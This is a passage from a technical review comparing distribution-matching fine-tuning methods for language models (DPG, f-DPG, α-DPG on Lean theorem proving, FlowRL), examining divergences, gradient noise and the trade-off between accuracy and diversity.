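Other tasks combined the two kinds of requirement, such as requiring every biography to be about an athlete and half to be about women. DPG got 92.9% athletes and 31.9% women. When the biographies had to be about scientists, who were rarest in the base model at 1.2%, it got 74.7% scientists and 28.8% women. These are partial but substantial successes for a single training run with no hand-tuned trade-off between the two goals.

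The 2022 paper repeated this type of task with slightly different requirements, and the baseline made a visible difference. With gender as the only constraint, the base model's forward KL to the target is 0.39. DPG raised it to 0.74 without the baseline and lowered it to 0.33 with the baseline. With four topics at once, the corresponding figures are 0.40, 0.53 and 0.30. The baseline improved constraint satisfaction in seven of the ten tasks and reduced drift from the base model in all ten. Korbak and colleagues also count ten improvements in forward KL, but their figures for the task combining gender and sports are 0.87 with the baseline and 0.24 without it. The forward KL of 0.00 they report for the untouched base model on the task combining gender and science can't be right either.

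Korbak and colleagues left RL out, arguing that a reward for individual texts cannot handle such requirements. But once DPG's procedure had computed λ, they could have given PPO the same target by using the reward λ·φ(x) and fixing β at 1. That run would have been a cleaner test than any of the six in the table, because the methods would have differed only in the divergence and the optimizer.

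## Four divergences to the same target: the f-DPG experiments

In 2023 Go and colleagues generalized DPG to a large family of divergences and called the result f-DPG. They trained models with four of these divergences (forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen-Shannon), with the same target and only the divergence changing within each comparison. The 2020 and 2022 papers lacked this kind of test. The experiments cover thirteen tasks and all three kinds of target, mostly with GPT-2 small. Four of the six authors worked at Naver, but the results count against forward KL, the divergence in the group's earlier algorithm, so bias toward its own method is not much of a worry.

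### One gradient formula for the whole family

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and let

D_f(π‖p) = Σ p(x)·f( π(x)/p(x) ).

For a text with p(x) = 0, the term becomes π(x) times f′(∞), the limit of the slope of f(t) as t goes to infinity. Setting f(t) = −ln t gives the forward KL, f(t) = t·ln t gives the reverse KL, and f(t) = |1−t|/2 gives total variation. Jensen-Shannon is the sum of KL(p‖m) and KL(π‖m), where m = (p+π)/2 is the average of the two distributions. Most authors halve that sum, but Go and colleagues do not.

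When the weights change, each term p·f(π/p) changes by f′(π/p)·∇π. Since ∇π = π·∇ln π, the whole gradient is

∇D_f(π‖p) = E_π[ f′( π(x)/p(x) )·∇ln π(x) ].

This is a policy gradient with −f′(π(x)/p(x)) as the pseudo-reward. Switching from one divergence to another only requires replacing one function. Replacing the KL penalty toward the base model with another f-divergence, by contrast, changes the target.

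With the reverse KL and a tilted target, the pseudo-reward is r(x)/β − ln(π(x)/a(x)) plus a constant that doesn't affect the average gradient. Apart from that constant, it is the ordinary penalized reward divided by β. Reverse-KL f-DPG is therefore KL-penalized RL without PPO's clipping or critic (a network that predicts the expected reward). It also keeps β fixed, so it avoids the six-nat controller that distorted the 2022 comparison. The experiments test the objective PPO is usually used to optimize, but they don't show how well PPO itself would do on the same targets.

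### How each divergence weights a sample

The next table gives the pseudo-reward for texts that the policy generates 100 times less often than the target distribution would, equally often, or 100 times more often, and for texts to which the target assigns zero probability.

| p(x)/π(x) | Forward KL: p/π | Reverse KL: ln(p/π) − 1 | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon: ln(1 + p/π) − ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
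| 100 | 100 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −5.6 | −0.5 | −0.68 |
| 0 | 0 | −∞ | −0.5 | −0.69 |

Only differences within a column matter, because training subtracts a baseline. Near the target, the baseline is about 1 for forward KL and −1 for reverse KL. Subtracting it changes the first three entries to 99, 0 and −0.99 for forward KL, and to 4.6, 0 and −4.6 for reverse KL.

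Reverse KL has by far the heaviest penalty for texts that the policy overproduces, and the penalty grows without limit as the target's probability falls toward zero. Go and colleagues attribute collapse to this penalty, which pushes the policy out of every region where the target is low and concentrates it in a few regions where the target is high. Reverse KL also does little to restore texts the policy has stopped producing often enough. The average pull on a group of texts is their pseudo-reward times the probability of sampling them. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the target but has shrunk to 0.01% of the policy's output. After subtracting the baseline, its average pull is 0.0099 under forward KL and 0.00046 under reverse KL, about a twentieth as much. Jensen-Shannon has a similarly weak pull, at 0.00039, but its penalty never exceeds 0.69, so it puts less pressure on the policy to drop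 the group in the first place.

### The noise in the forward-KL gradient

The strong pull of forward KL has a drawback, because it depends on rare samples with large weights. In the same example, with 258 texts per batch (the usual size in these experiments), about one batch in 40 includes a text from the missing group. The other batches contain no information about the group. When a text from the group does appear, it has a weight of 99, while the other 257 texts have a combined weight of about −2.5, so that one text determines nearly the whole update.

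The variance of the forward-KL pseudo-reward is

E_π[ (p(x)/π(x))² ] − 1,

which statisticians call the chi-squared divergence between target and policy. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that this divergence determines how accurate importance sampling is. On the sample size it requires, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in a fairly general setting one needs about exp(KL(p‖π)) samples, and that fewer will not do.

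For a filtered target and an untrained policy, that number is 1/Z, or about 1,000 for the word "amazing" and 125,000 for "Wikileaks". Before training, the pseudo-reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 32 for "amazing" and 350 for "Wikileaks". The requirement shrinks as the policy approaches the target, so the gradient is least reliable at the start of training.

Go and colleagues plot the standard deviation of the pseudo-rewards during training and link the slow progress of forward KL to its high values. The plots somewhat exaggerate the difference between methods, because part of it is only a matter of scale. At the first step of a yes-or-no task, all acceptable texts share one ratio p/π and all other texts share another. Once the baseline is subtracted, every divergence that is finite for the target therefore gives each text a weight proportional to b(x) − Z, where Z is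 the acceptance rate. The methods then differ only by a constant factor, and the Adam optimizer removes most of this difference because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Forward KL becomes meaningfully noisier only later, when the policy has moved and the ratios among acceptable texts have spread out.

### Sentiment: reverse KL collapses

In the first task, GPT-2 small generated texts of 40 tokens, and a classifier estimated the probability φ(x) that each was positive. The reward was ln φ(x), with β = 0.1, so the tilted target is proportional to a(x)·φ(x)^10. The factor φ(x)^10 is 1 for a text that the classifier rates at 100%, about a third at 90%, and about a thousandth at 50%.

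Training with reverse KL produced by far the lowest reverse KL and the highest sentiment score, but it also moved the model far from the base model and did not reduce the other three divergences. Training with any of the other three reduced all four divergences, and Jensen-Shannon did best overall.

The table gives the text metrics for this task and for the word task described below. Entropy is for the whole text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the texts are to a separate model, DistilGPT-2, and lower values mean more fluent text. Self-BLEU depends on the number of samples compared, so the Self-BLEU values here are not comparable with those from 2022.

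| Divergence | Sentiment: entropy | Sentiment: Self-BLEU-5 | Sentiment: perplexity | Words: satisfaction | Words: Self-BLEU-5 | Words: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 159 | 0.62 | 58.9 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 90.6 |
| Total variation | 158 | 0.65 | 59.5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 80.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 158 | 0.64 | 59.7 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 79.5 |
| Reverse KL | 151 | 0.70 | 53.2 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 79.5 |

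On sentiment, the reverse-KL policy wrote texts that were more fluent and more alike. The gap of 8 nats in entropy is no larger than the spread Go and colleagues report for each figure (8 to 10 nats), but the gap in Self-BLEU-5 is several times its spread of 0.01. Neither gap alone would prove collapse, since a policy that complies better with the requirement should have less variety. The forward KL is stronger evidence because it stayed high, which means the policy was missing texts to which the target gives substantial probability.

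The printed samples illustrate the trade-off. All six reverse-KL texts have a sentiment score of 1.00, and most read like advertising copy, with subjects including a Japanese art promoter, a blockchain course and a breakfast cereal. Three of the six Jensen-Shannon texts score 0.06 or less, although the target multiplies the probability of such texts by less than a trillionth. Six samples are too few to estimate a rate, but this kind of failure is expected when the penalty for a forbidden text is capped at 0.69.

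### Required words: forward KL comes last on its own measure

Each task in the second group required the text to contain one word: "amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" or "Wikileaks". Only "restaurant" had not been used in the earlier papers, and GPT-2 writes it in about 6 texts in 10,000. Go and colleagues trained toward both the filtered and the tilted target for each word. The filtered runs compare only three divergences because reverse KL is infinite for that target.

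Every method brought the policy closer to the target on every divergence that could be measured. But averaged over the four words, the policy trained on forward KL ended up farther from the target than all the others, even when measured by forward KL. For most targets, the same one or two methods led on all the measures, although Go and colleagues had expected each method to do best on the divergence it minimizes. Sentiment was one of the few exceptions.

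Poor tuning is unlikely to explain forward KL's weaker results. Go and colleagues deliberately favored forward KL by choosing the learning rate and other settings with it, then using those settings for all four methods. This makes the ranking of the other three less certain, because each might have improved with its own settings.

The experiments also tested whether larger batches would help. On "amazing", batches of 2,048 texts reduced the variance of the forward-KL gradient, but the method still lagged. Noise could still be the explanation, since 2,048 is only about twice the number of samples that the exponential rule requires at the start of training, but a modest increase in computing is not enough to fix the problem. Two further checks gave no reason to change the ranking. Subtracting a baseline helped every method, reverse KL most of all because of its large negative pseudo-rewards,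 and using the exact normalizer instead of a running estimate made no significant difference.

A tilted target does not put the word in every text, so a satisfaction figure below 1 in the table is not necessarily a shortfall. With β = 0.1, as in the sentiment task, the tilt multiplies the odds of the word by exp(10), or about 22,000. The target then contains "amazing" in 96% of texts and "restaurant" in 93%, but "amusing" in only 57% and "Wikileaks" in 15%. The average over these four words is 65%. The reverse-KL figure can only come from tilted targets. If the other figures do too, and β was again 0.1, then Jensen-Shannon's 0.66 nearly matches the target average and forward KL's 0.45 falls short of it.

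Self-BLEU-5 was 0.66 or 0.67 for every method, and Go and colleagues found no significant difference in the diversity of the texts, although reverse KL tended toward lower entropy. Reverse KL therefore caused a visible loss of diversity on the sentiment target but almost none on the word tasks. One plausible reason is that any text containing the word gets the full reward, so the policy can't increase its reward by favoring a particular kind of text. The sentiment reward is graded, and raising φ to the tenth power favors the most effusive texts.

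### Proportions, summaries and code

f-DPG also made it possible to try the reverse KL on a target that sets proportions, a test missing from the 2022 paper. Starting from the GPT-2 trained on biographies, Go and colleagues asked for half the texts to be about women and all of them to be about science. Reverse KL gave the best results of the four, and forward KL was again the weakest. The objective of KL-penalized RL can thus handle a proportion in practice, though at the price of lower entropy.

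Another task concerned regard, a classifier's estimate of how favorably a sentence portrays a group of people. GPT-2's texts about Muslims had an average regard of 0.385, against 0.568 for texts about Christians, and the target distribution raised the average for Muslims to match the one for Christians. Training increased the ratio of the two averages from 0.677 to 0.801, averaged over the methods, which closed a little under 40% of the gap to a ratio of 1.

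Total variation did poorly here. Its pseudo-reward is 0.5 for any text the policy underproduces, however slightly, and −0.5 for any text it overproduces. The other three pseudo-rewards approach a constant as the policy nears the target, so subtracting the baseline makes their updates shrink toward zero, while total variation's updates stay the same size. The base model was already close to the target in this task, and the noise in these updates kept the policy from converging to it.

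In two tasks with prompts, the target distribution kept only outputs that passed a filter. In one, T5-small summarized news articles, and a summary passed if it named at least four people, places or other entities and all of them occurred in the article. In the other, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters completed Python functions, which passed if they ran without raising an exception. Training raised the share of outputs that passed in both tasks. The summaries also overlapped more with human-written ones, which training did not use, and the code broke fewer Python style rules, although the filters tested for neither. In both tasks, minimizing Jensen-Shannon divergence brought the model closer to the target than minimizing forward KL did.

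### From 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters

Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with GPT-2 models of increasing size, up to 1.5 billion parameters, to test whether the choice of divergence still matters in larger models. The sentiment score rose steadily with size under every divergence, but the methods kept roughly the same order in both sentiment score and entropy, so a larger model did not compensate for a worse objective. Go and colleagues take the smooth trend as a sign that their findings will extend to still larger models. That is a long extrapolation from one task and one family of models, the largest of which is small by present standards.

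### A target within the model's reach

The choice of divergence can affect the outcome if the policy cannot represent the target or if training stops before the policy reaches it. The experiments above do not show which explanation applies, because nobody knows whether GPT-2 small can represent their targets.

Go and colleagues therefore tested a case where the optimal policy is known. They took a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it back toward the original GPT-2. The policy and target have the same architecture, so some setting of the policy's weights reproduces the target exactly. They ran each method with three random seeds.

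Training with total variation or Jensen-Shannon moved the policy quickly and steadily toward the target. Forward KL lagged well behind on every measure, and its policy even moved away from the target in total variation distance. The lag therefore can't be a compromise forced by limited capacity. It probably comes from the gradient estimate, whose pseudo-rewards again varied widely.

Under reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply early in training, as in the sentiment task, but it then recovered and the policy converged to the target. Collapse under reverse KL can therefore be temporary, so the measured diversity of an RL-trained model depends on when training stops. A run that ends before entropy recovers will look as if the objective had permanently reduced diversity. Recovery may well require a target that the policy can represent, as it could here, and enough remaining diversity for the policy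 to sample the lost texts.

The experiment lacks a control trained on exact samples from the original GPT-2. The model can generate any number of these, and ordinary supervised training on them minimizes the forward KL without importance weights. If that run had converged quickly, it would have shown that forward KL is a good objective with a bad gradient estimate. Without that control, the result applies only to forward KL as DPG estimates it from the policy's own samples.

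### Forward KL with better samples

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which came from outside Naver, supplies part of the missing evidence. It trains DPG and PPO toward the same targets on three tasks and measures both KL divergences. A 33-million-parameter model writes toxic stories in the first task, and GPT-2 medium writes one-star reviews in the second. The third task is infilling, where the model writes 15 tokens that lead into a given 10-token passage.

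| Task | DPG: forward KL | DPG: reverse KL | PPO: forward KL | PPO: reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| One-star reviews | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| Infilling | 4.90 | 13.27 | 14.07 | 19.37 |

On toxic stories, each method does better on the KL it minimizes, a pattern Go and colleagues had expected but mostly failed to find. On reviews, DPG does better on both KLs, although PPO's results varied so much that the lead is uncertain. DPG's lead is clearest on infilling, where exact samples from the target are easy to get because any 25-token text from the base model is a correct example of 15 tokens leading into the next 10. DPG trained on these samples, while PPO trained only on its own. The story and review targets were also closer to the base model than the sentiment target of Go and colleagues, since they multiply a text's probability by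 the classifier's estimate once instead of ten times. Forward KL thus does well when the samples are exact or the target is close to the base model, as one would expect if noise was the main problem.

A newer comparison partly fits the same explanation. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to spread its answers over five categories in set proportions. They compared forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and squared error. In the simplest version, the model had to name any one of five correct items, such as the oceans. Forward KL came closest to the target in all sixteen combinations of prompt, target and measure on held-out questions.

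Here the ratio p/π is taken over five categories instead of whole texts, and Kulkarni and colleagues estimated π by counting answers in groups of 32. Any category that appears in a group has a frequency of at least 1/32, so with equal target shares the forward-KL weight is at most 6.4, and the huge weights that hampered DPG cannot occur. Forward KL still produced more invalid answers than Jensen-Shannon, 1.9% against 0.6% with equal shares and the options listed in the prompt.

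The ranking changed when Kulkarni and colleagues added a reward for correctness. The model now had to solve mathematics problems in five human languages, or programming problems in five programming languages, again in set proportions. Reverse KL gave the closest match in five of the six combinations of dataset and target. The methods were often too close to separate when the languages had equal shares, but the gaps were larger on the three targets that excluded two of the languages, and reverse KL led on all three. Kulkarni and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and they conclude that no divergence is best in both settings. The weights were just as bounded in these tasks, so noise from extreme ratios does not explain why forward KL fell behind.

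Results from preference training are another reason not to attribute all the differences to noise. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of paired responses, one preferred and one rejected, and draws no samples from the policy. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO as minimizing the forward KL, KL(p‖π), between the tilted target p and the policy π, though the paper swaps the names "forward" and "reverse". On a dialogue task with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's responses to the starting model's 58% of the time, compared with 73% for EXO, a related method that minimizes the reverse KL, and 80.5% for the best of the α-divergences, a family that includes both KLs as limits.

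Forward KL did worst here even though no importance weights were computed from the policy's samples. But a judge who compares single responses favors a model that concentrates on good ones, and win rates do not measure lost variety. Kruszewski and colleagues later built α-divergences into DPG itself and measured both success and variety on theorem proving.

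## Theorem proving in Lean: accuracy against coverage

Diversity is directly useful in theorem proving. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program, the proof checker, can verify step by step. A user can sample 256 proofs of a theorem, run them all through the checker and keep any that passes, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. The extra attempts help only if they differ from one another. On a mathematics question without a checker, the user has to choose among conflicting answers, often by majority vote, which discards a correct answer that appears only once.

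The checker also provides an unusually reliable reward. Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof, whereas a sentiment classifier can give a high score to a text that nobody would call positive. Kruszewski and colleagues used both features to test DPG on a current reasoning model, with a range of divergences between forward and reverse KL.

### From forward KL to plain RL

Each theorem has its own filtered target p, where b(x) = 1 if the checker accepts proof x. Each theorem also has its own Z, which is the base model's success rate on that theorem.

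The α-divergences are the f-divergences with

f(t) = (t^α − αt − (1−α)) / (α(α−1)).

They approach the forward KL as α goes to 0 and the reverse KL as α goes to 1. Inserting this f into the general gradient of f-DPG gives the pseudo-reward of the new method, α-DPG:

R(x) = ( (p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1 ) / (1−α).

At α = 0 this is p/π − 1, the DPG weight with its baseline. Raising α shrinks the differences among correct proofs. If the policy generates a correct proof 100 times less often than the target would, p/π raised to the power 1−α is 100 at α = 0, 10 at α = 0.5, 1.6 at α = 0.9 and 1.005 at α = 0.999. For an incorrect proof it is 0 at all four values of α. Near α = 1, all correct proofs therefore get about the same weight and all incorrect ones get the same lower weight, which is the REINFORCE rule.

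Kruszewski and colleagues prove an identity that explains this limit. Let s be the policy's success rate on a theorem and π₊ the policy restricted to its correct proofs. Then

D_α(π, p) = (1 − s^α)/(α(1−α)) + s^α·D_α(π₊, p).

The first term penalizes failures, and the second penalizes a wrong mixture of correct proofs. As α goes to 0, the formula becomes −ln s + KL(p‖π₊), the same expression used to explain DPG's plateau on GPT-2. With a success rate of 0.6, the first term is 0.51 at α = 0, 0.90 at α = 0.5, 4.1 at α = 0.9 and about 400 at α = 0.999. The second term stays bounded as long as the policy can still write each kind of correct proof, so training near α = 1 puts almost no pressure on the policy to keep the mixture right.

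The reverse-KL end of the scale therefore corresponds to RL without a KL penalty. KL-penalized RL is not on the scale because its target is tilted, but it comes close to the reverse-KL end when β is small.

### Rejection sampling as forward-KL matching

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning looks unlike RL, but it follows the same gradient as DPG. The forward-KL gradient is an average over the policy's samples, and importance weights can turn it into an average over the base model's samples:

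−E_π[ (p/π)·∇ln π ] = −E_a[ (p/a)·∇ln π ] = −(1/Z)·E_a[ b·∇ln π ].

The last expression corresponds to supervised training on the base model's correct proofs. The GPT-2 run on 4,600 texts containing "amazing" used the same kind of training.

The factor 1/Z matters when there are many theorems. The forward KL averaged over theorems gives each theorem the same total weight, whereas pooling all correct proofs gives a theorem that the base model proves half the time 50 times the weight of one it proves 1% of the time. The identity is therefore exact only if the training set contains the same number of correct proofs of each theorem, or weights the proofs so that each theorem counts equally.

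Kruszewski and colleagues note two practical advantages of sampling from the policy instead. The policy's success rate rises during training, so fewer samples are wasted, and the policy keeps generating new samples, so the model can't overfit to a fixed pool. However, their baselines don't include rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so the size of these advantages on Lean is unknown.

### Four proofs per theorem

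In practice, α-DPG drops the formula's constant 1/(1−α), caps the pseudo-reward at 10, and subtracts the average pseudo-reward of the other proofs of the same theorem. These changes matter most at the forward-KL end. Without the cap, training was unstable when α was 0.5 or less.

The pseudo-reward also depends on Z. In each training step the policy generates four proofs of a theorem, and Z is estimated as the average of a(x)·b(x)/π(x) over them, with a minimum of 0.0001. This requires no extra samples, but it prevents the ratio p/π from exceeding 4, because the ratio is now one proof's value of a·b/π divided by the average of four such values. The cap of 10 therefore never takes effect.

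If only one of the four proofs is correct, its ratio is exactly 4, whether the policy writes that proof too often or too rarely. On hard theorems, most groups that contain a correct proof contain exactly one; the share is 85% when the policy succeeds 10% of the time. For groups with one correct proof, the update has the same direction as in ordinary RL with a leave-one-out baseline, and α changes only its size.

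The size still matters because it sets the balance between theorems. If the correct proofs within a group have equal ratios, then at α = 0 their total weight is three times as large in a group with one success as in a group with three. Ordinary RL with the same baseline gives the two groups equal weight. Some of low α's benefit on hard theorems may therefore come from this extra weight rather than from preserving a mixture of proofs. RL could get the same extra weight by rescaling its rewards.

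An earlier version of the paper estimated Z in advance from 128 base-model samples, and there the cap did have an effect. At the start of training, a correct proof has a ratio of 1/Z. With α = 0, the cap reduces the weight for every theorem that the base model proves in fewer than one in 11 attempts, which includes many of the theorems where forward KL is supposed to help most. With α = 0.5, the threshold is one in 121. Kruszewski and colleagues compared the two ways of estimating Z and found no clear advantage for the 128 samples. Both limit the large ratios that make exact forward-KL training noisy, so neither shows how exact training would perform.

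When no proof in a group is correct, the theorem contributes nothing to the update. The policy generated about 100,000 proofs for roughly 10,000 theorems during training, or about ten per theorem. If its success rate on a theorem is 1%, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten proofs is correct.

### The models and the results

The base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone supervised training on Lean proofs. The theorems came from Lean Workbook, a collection of formalized problems, filtered to about 10,000 solvable ones. Of these, 200 formed the test set. Every method trained for 200 steps, with 512 proof attempts per step and a limit of 1,024 tokens per attempt. After training, each model generated 256 proof attempts for each test theorem.

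Plain GRPO had no KL penalty, and the "high KL" version used β = 0.1. Two other variants are meant to increase diversity. Pass@k training rewards a group of proofs if it contains at least one success, and Rewarding the Unlikely favors correct proofs to which the policy assigns low probability. RLOO, ReMax and GPG are also policy-gradient methods without a critic, and they differ from GRPO mainly in the baseline or in how they limit updates.

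The last column of the table gives two numbers. The first counts the test theorems that the base model failed to prove in all 256 attempts but the trained model proved at least once, and the second counts the reverse. Premise entropy measures the variety of earlier results cited in a model's proofs.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 | Premise entropy | Theorems gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.553 | 0.865 | 4.14 | |
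| GRPO | 0.700 | 0.810 | 2.60 | – |
| GRPO, high KL | 0.607 | 0.870 | 3.94 | – |
| Pass@k training | 0.559 | 0.875 | 4.27 | 4 / 2 |
| Rewarding the Unlikely | 0.677 | 0.860 | 3.23 | 6 / 7 |
| ReMax | 0.696 | 0.845 | 2.92 | 6 / 10 |
| RLOO | 0.705 | 0.815 | 2.45 | 5 / 15 |
| GPG | 0.718 | 0.810 | 2.54 | 3 / 14 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 0.618 | 0.880 | 3.90 | 7 / 4 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 0.621 | 0.885 | 3.87 | 7 / 3 |
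| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 0.628 | 0.865 | 3.86 | 6 / 6 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 0.648 | 0.865 | 3.68 | 4 / 4 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 0.670 | 0.860 | 3.47 | 4 / 5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 0.717 | 0.815 | 2.54 | 6 / 16 |

The two dashes mark methods whose published counts come from a different evaluation. Plain GRPO has 49 unsolved theorems by those counts, but a pass@256 of 0.810 implies 38.

Raising α from 0 toward 1 increases accuracy but reduces coverage, and at α = 0.999 the results are close to those of RLOO, as the limit predicts. Plain GRPO does much better than the base model with one attempt but worse with 16. Chance would not readily produce the loss of coverage seen under plain RL. GPG lost 14 theorems and gained 3, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 80.

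### Few theorems separate the leaders

The claim that α-DPG has the best coverage rests on very few theorems. With α = 0.25, the model solved 177 of the 200, against 175 for Pass@k training, 174 for GRPO with the high KL penalty, and 173 for the base model. Each score has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, or between four and five theorems. Comparing models on the same theorems is more sensitive, but a lead of three is still too small to show that α-DPG is better than the penalized GRPO. In the most favorable case, α-DPG solved every theorem that the penalized GRPO solved and three more. If neither method were better, a three-to-nothing split in one direction or the other would occur one time in four.

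Kruszewski and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recomputes the scores on resampled test results. It can't capture the variation between training runs, which appears to be substantial. The model trained with α = 0.96 solved 172 theorems and the one trained with α = 0.97 solved 163, although such a small change in α should have almost no effect. In the earlier version, α = 0.5 had the best coverage, also with 177 theorems, and α = 0.25 solved one more theorem than the penalized GRPO at the same accuracy, 0.598.

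The penalized GRPO is also the most informative comparison. With β = 0.1, a theorem that the base model proves once in 256 attempts would have a success rate of 99% under the tilted target, so this target nearly matches the filtered target of α-DPG. But the experiments include thirteen values of α and only this one strong setting of β. Choosing the best of thirteen runs favors α-DPG, since nobody tuned the penalty. GRPO runs with β between 0 and 0.1 would probably also trace a curve between accuracy and coverage, but no such curve is available to compare with the one for α.

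Other differences in training make small gaps harder to interpret. Kruszewski and colleagues trained α-DPG in float16, a number format that reduces rounding errors in the probability ratios, but do not say whether they did the same for the baselines. Pass@k training used half the learning rate of the other methods. Pass@k training and Rewarding the Unlikely drew 32 proofs for each of 16 theorems per step, while the other methods drew 4 proofs for each of 128 theorems.

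At intermediate settings, α-DPG performs about as well as the better diversity-preserving RL methods. Rewarding the Unlikely and α-DPG with α = 0.9 both solved 172 theorems, with accuracies of 0.677 and 0.670, respectively. The safest conclusion is that α-DPG offers a convenient and fairly predictable way to choose a balance between accuracy and coverage.

### Against the base model

With 256 attempts per theorem, the model trained with α = 0.25 proved seven theorems that the base model did not, and missed three that the base model proved. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if training had no effect on coverage. Chance also affects whether a rarely proved theorem counts as proved. If a model proves a theorem in 0.2% of attempts, 256 attempts include a success only 40% of the time, so two evaluations of the same model would often give different results for that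 theorem.

The gain in accuracy is much better supported. Accuracy rose by nearly seven points, from 0.553 to 0.621, with no sign of lost coverage. Plain RL raised single-attempt accuracy by at least about twice as much but lost coverage in doing so.

Kruszewski and colleagues break these changes down by difficulty. They call a theorem easy for a model if at least 80% of the model's attempts succeed, medium if 20% to 80% do, hard if some but fewer than 20% do, and unsolved if none do. The base model starts with 64 easy theorems, 64 medium, 45 hard and 27 unsolved.

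Training with α = 0.999 made 53 of the medium theorems easy. Of the 45 hard theorems, 24 became medium or easy, 7 stayed hard, and 14 became unsolved. With α = 0.25, only 26 medium theorems became easy and 14 hard ones became medium, but only 3 hard ones became unsolved. GRPO with the high KL penalty had a similar pattern in its separate evaluation, where 34 medium theorems became easy and 3 hard ones became unsolved. *Distribution Matching Prevents Mode Collapse in Training Reasoning Models* (2026), a summary of the work for a general audience, acknowledges this similarity. A strong KL penalty thus also avoids most of the loss of hard theorems, without matching an explicit target.

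### Variety in tactics and premises

A Lean proof consists of tactics, which are commands that break a goal into simpler ones, and premises, which are the known results that tactics invoke. Kruszewski and colleagues computed the entropy of each model's tactics and premises across its 256 proofs. The base model's premise entropy was 4.14, equivalent to an even choice among 63 premises. The equivalent number fell to 48 at α = 0.25 and to 13 at α = 0.999, the same as for GPG. Tactic entropy fell similarly, from 2.81 in the base model to 2.65 at α = 0.25 and 1.57 at α = 0.999.

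Across models, higher entropy generally goes with higher pass@256 and lower pass@1. Accuracy alone explains part of this relation, because the entropy measure includes failed proofs, so a policy loses entropy when it stops making varied mistakes. Entropy also doesn't predict the small differences among the models with the highest coverage. Penalized GRPO had slightly higher premise entropy than the α = 0.25 model but slightly lower coverage.

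For one test theorem, each model wrote 16 proofs, and all 16 from the GRPO model were identical. The base model assigned high probability to these and to the other models' proofs, which suggests that training mostly shifted probability among proofs the base model could already write. A single theorem can't establish how common such complete collapse is.

### A trade-off the target does not contain

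Accuracy and coverage do not conflict in the filtered target. Sampling from it proves every theorem for which the base model has any correct proof on the first attempt, and it keeps all of those proofs. A policy that matched it on the test theorems would score at least 0.865 on both measures. With one attempt per theorem, the most accurate model in the experiments (α = 0.997) scored 0.723, and the model with the best coverage scored 0.621.

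Every run therefore ended far from the target. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open how much of α's effect comes from the path of training and how much from the limits of what the network can represent. They propose separating the two by raising α gradually during training. If a model trained this way kept more diversity than one trained at high α throughout, the path would matter. They attribute the lost diversity to the divergence rather than to the target, but other researchers dispute this.

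Low-α models may also have lost fewer proofs simply because training had altered them less. After 200 steps, their accuracy had changed less. Comparing α-DPG with earlier GRPO checkpoints at equal pass@1 would show whether α adds anything beyond slower training.

### Two other models

The earlier version adds results for two smaller models. Kimina-Prover-Distill-1.7B, another Lean prover, was trained with a limit of 8,192 tokens per proof. Only the GRPO and α = 0.5 models were ready for comparison. GRPO's advantage over the base model nearly vanished at large k. The α-DPG model overtook GRPO beyond 16 attempts and stayed above the base model throughout. This agrees with the main experiment, but the result is preliminary and comes from one setting.

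The other model, Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, was trained on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers, and tested on a different set called Minerva. GRPO raised pass@1 from 0.114 to 0.309 and barely changed pass@256, which went from 0.618 to 0.610. Because GRPO lost so little coverage, α-DPG had less to preserve. The best coverage, 0.647, came from α-DPG with α = 0.9 and was less than four points above GRPO's, while its accuracy of 0.215 was more than nine points below. Lower values of α did no better on coverage. Kruszewski and colleagues suspected that the cause was estimating Z from four samples, although the same estimate later did no clear harm on Lean.

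## Mathematical reasoning: reward-distribution matching against PPO and GRPO

The best-known comparison on mathematics and code, *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), comes from outside the DPG line of work. *FlowRL* reports that, in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, matching a reward distribution gave higher accuracy and more varied solutions than PPO or GRPO. Its loss comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward.

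### FlowRL's target and loss

FlowRL trains toward the tilted target with β = 1/15 (Zhu and colleagues write β for the inverse, 15). To get the reward r, it scores eight answers to the same question, subtracts their mean score from each score and divides by their standard deviation, as GRPO does.

The normalizer Z differs from question to question. FlowRL estimates ln Z with a small three-layer network, which starts from random weights and takes the language model's internal representation of the question as input. Call this estimate ζ. If the policy had reached the target, ln π(x) would equal ln a(x) + r(x)/β − ln Z for every answer, so the error

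δ(x) = ζ + ln(π(x)/a(x)) − r(x)/β

would be zero everywhere. The trajectory-balance loss is the square of this error, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it.

Zhu and colleagues made two changes for long chains of reasoning. A log-probability is a sum over tokens, and gradients exploded with answers of up to 8,192 tokens, so they divided ln(π(x)/a(x)) by the answer's length L. Training also reused each batch of answers for several updates, during which the policy moved away from π_old, the version that generated them. To correct for this, they multiplied each squared error by the importance weight π(x)/π_old(x), which they clipped to a narrow range around 1 and treated as a constant when computing the gradient.

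### The gradient of the squared loss

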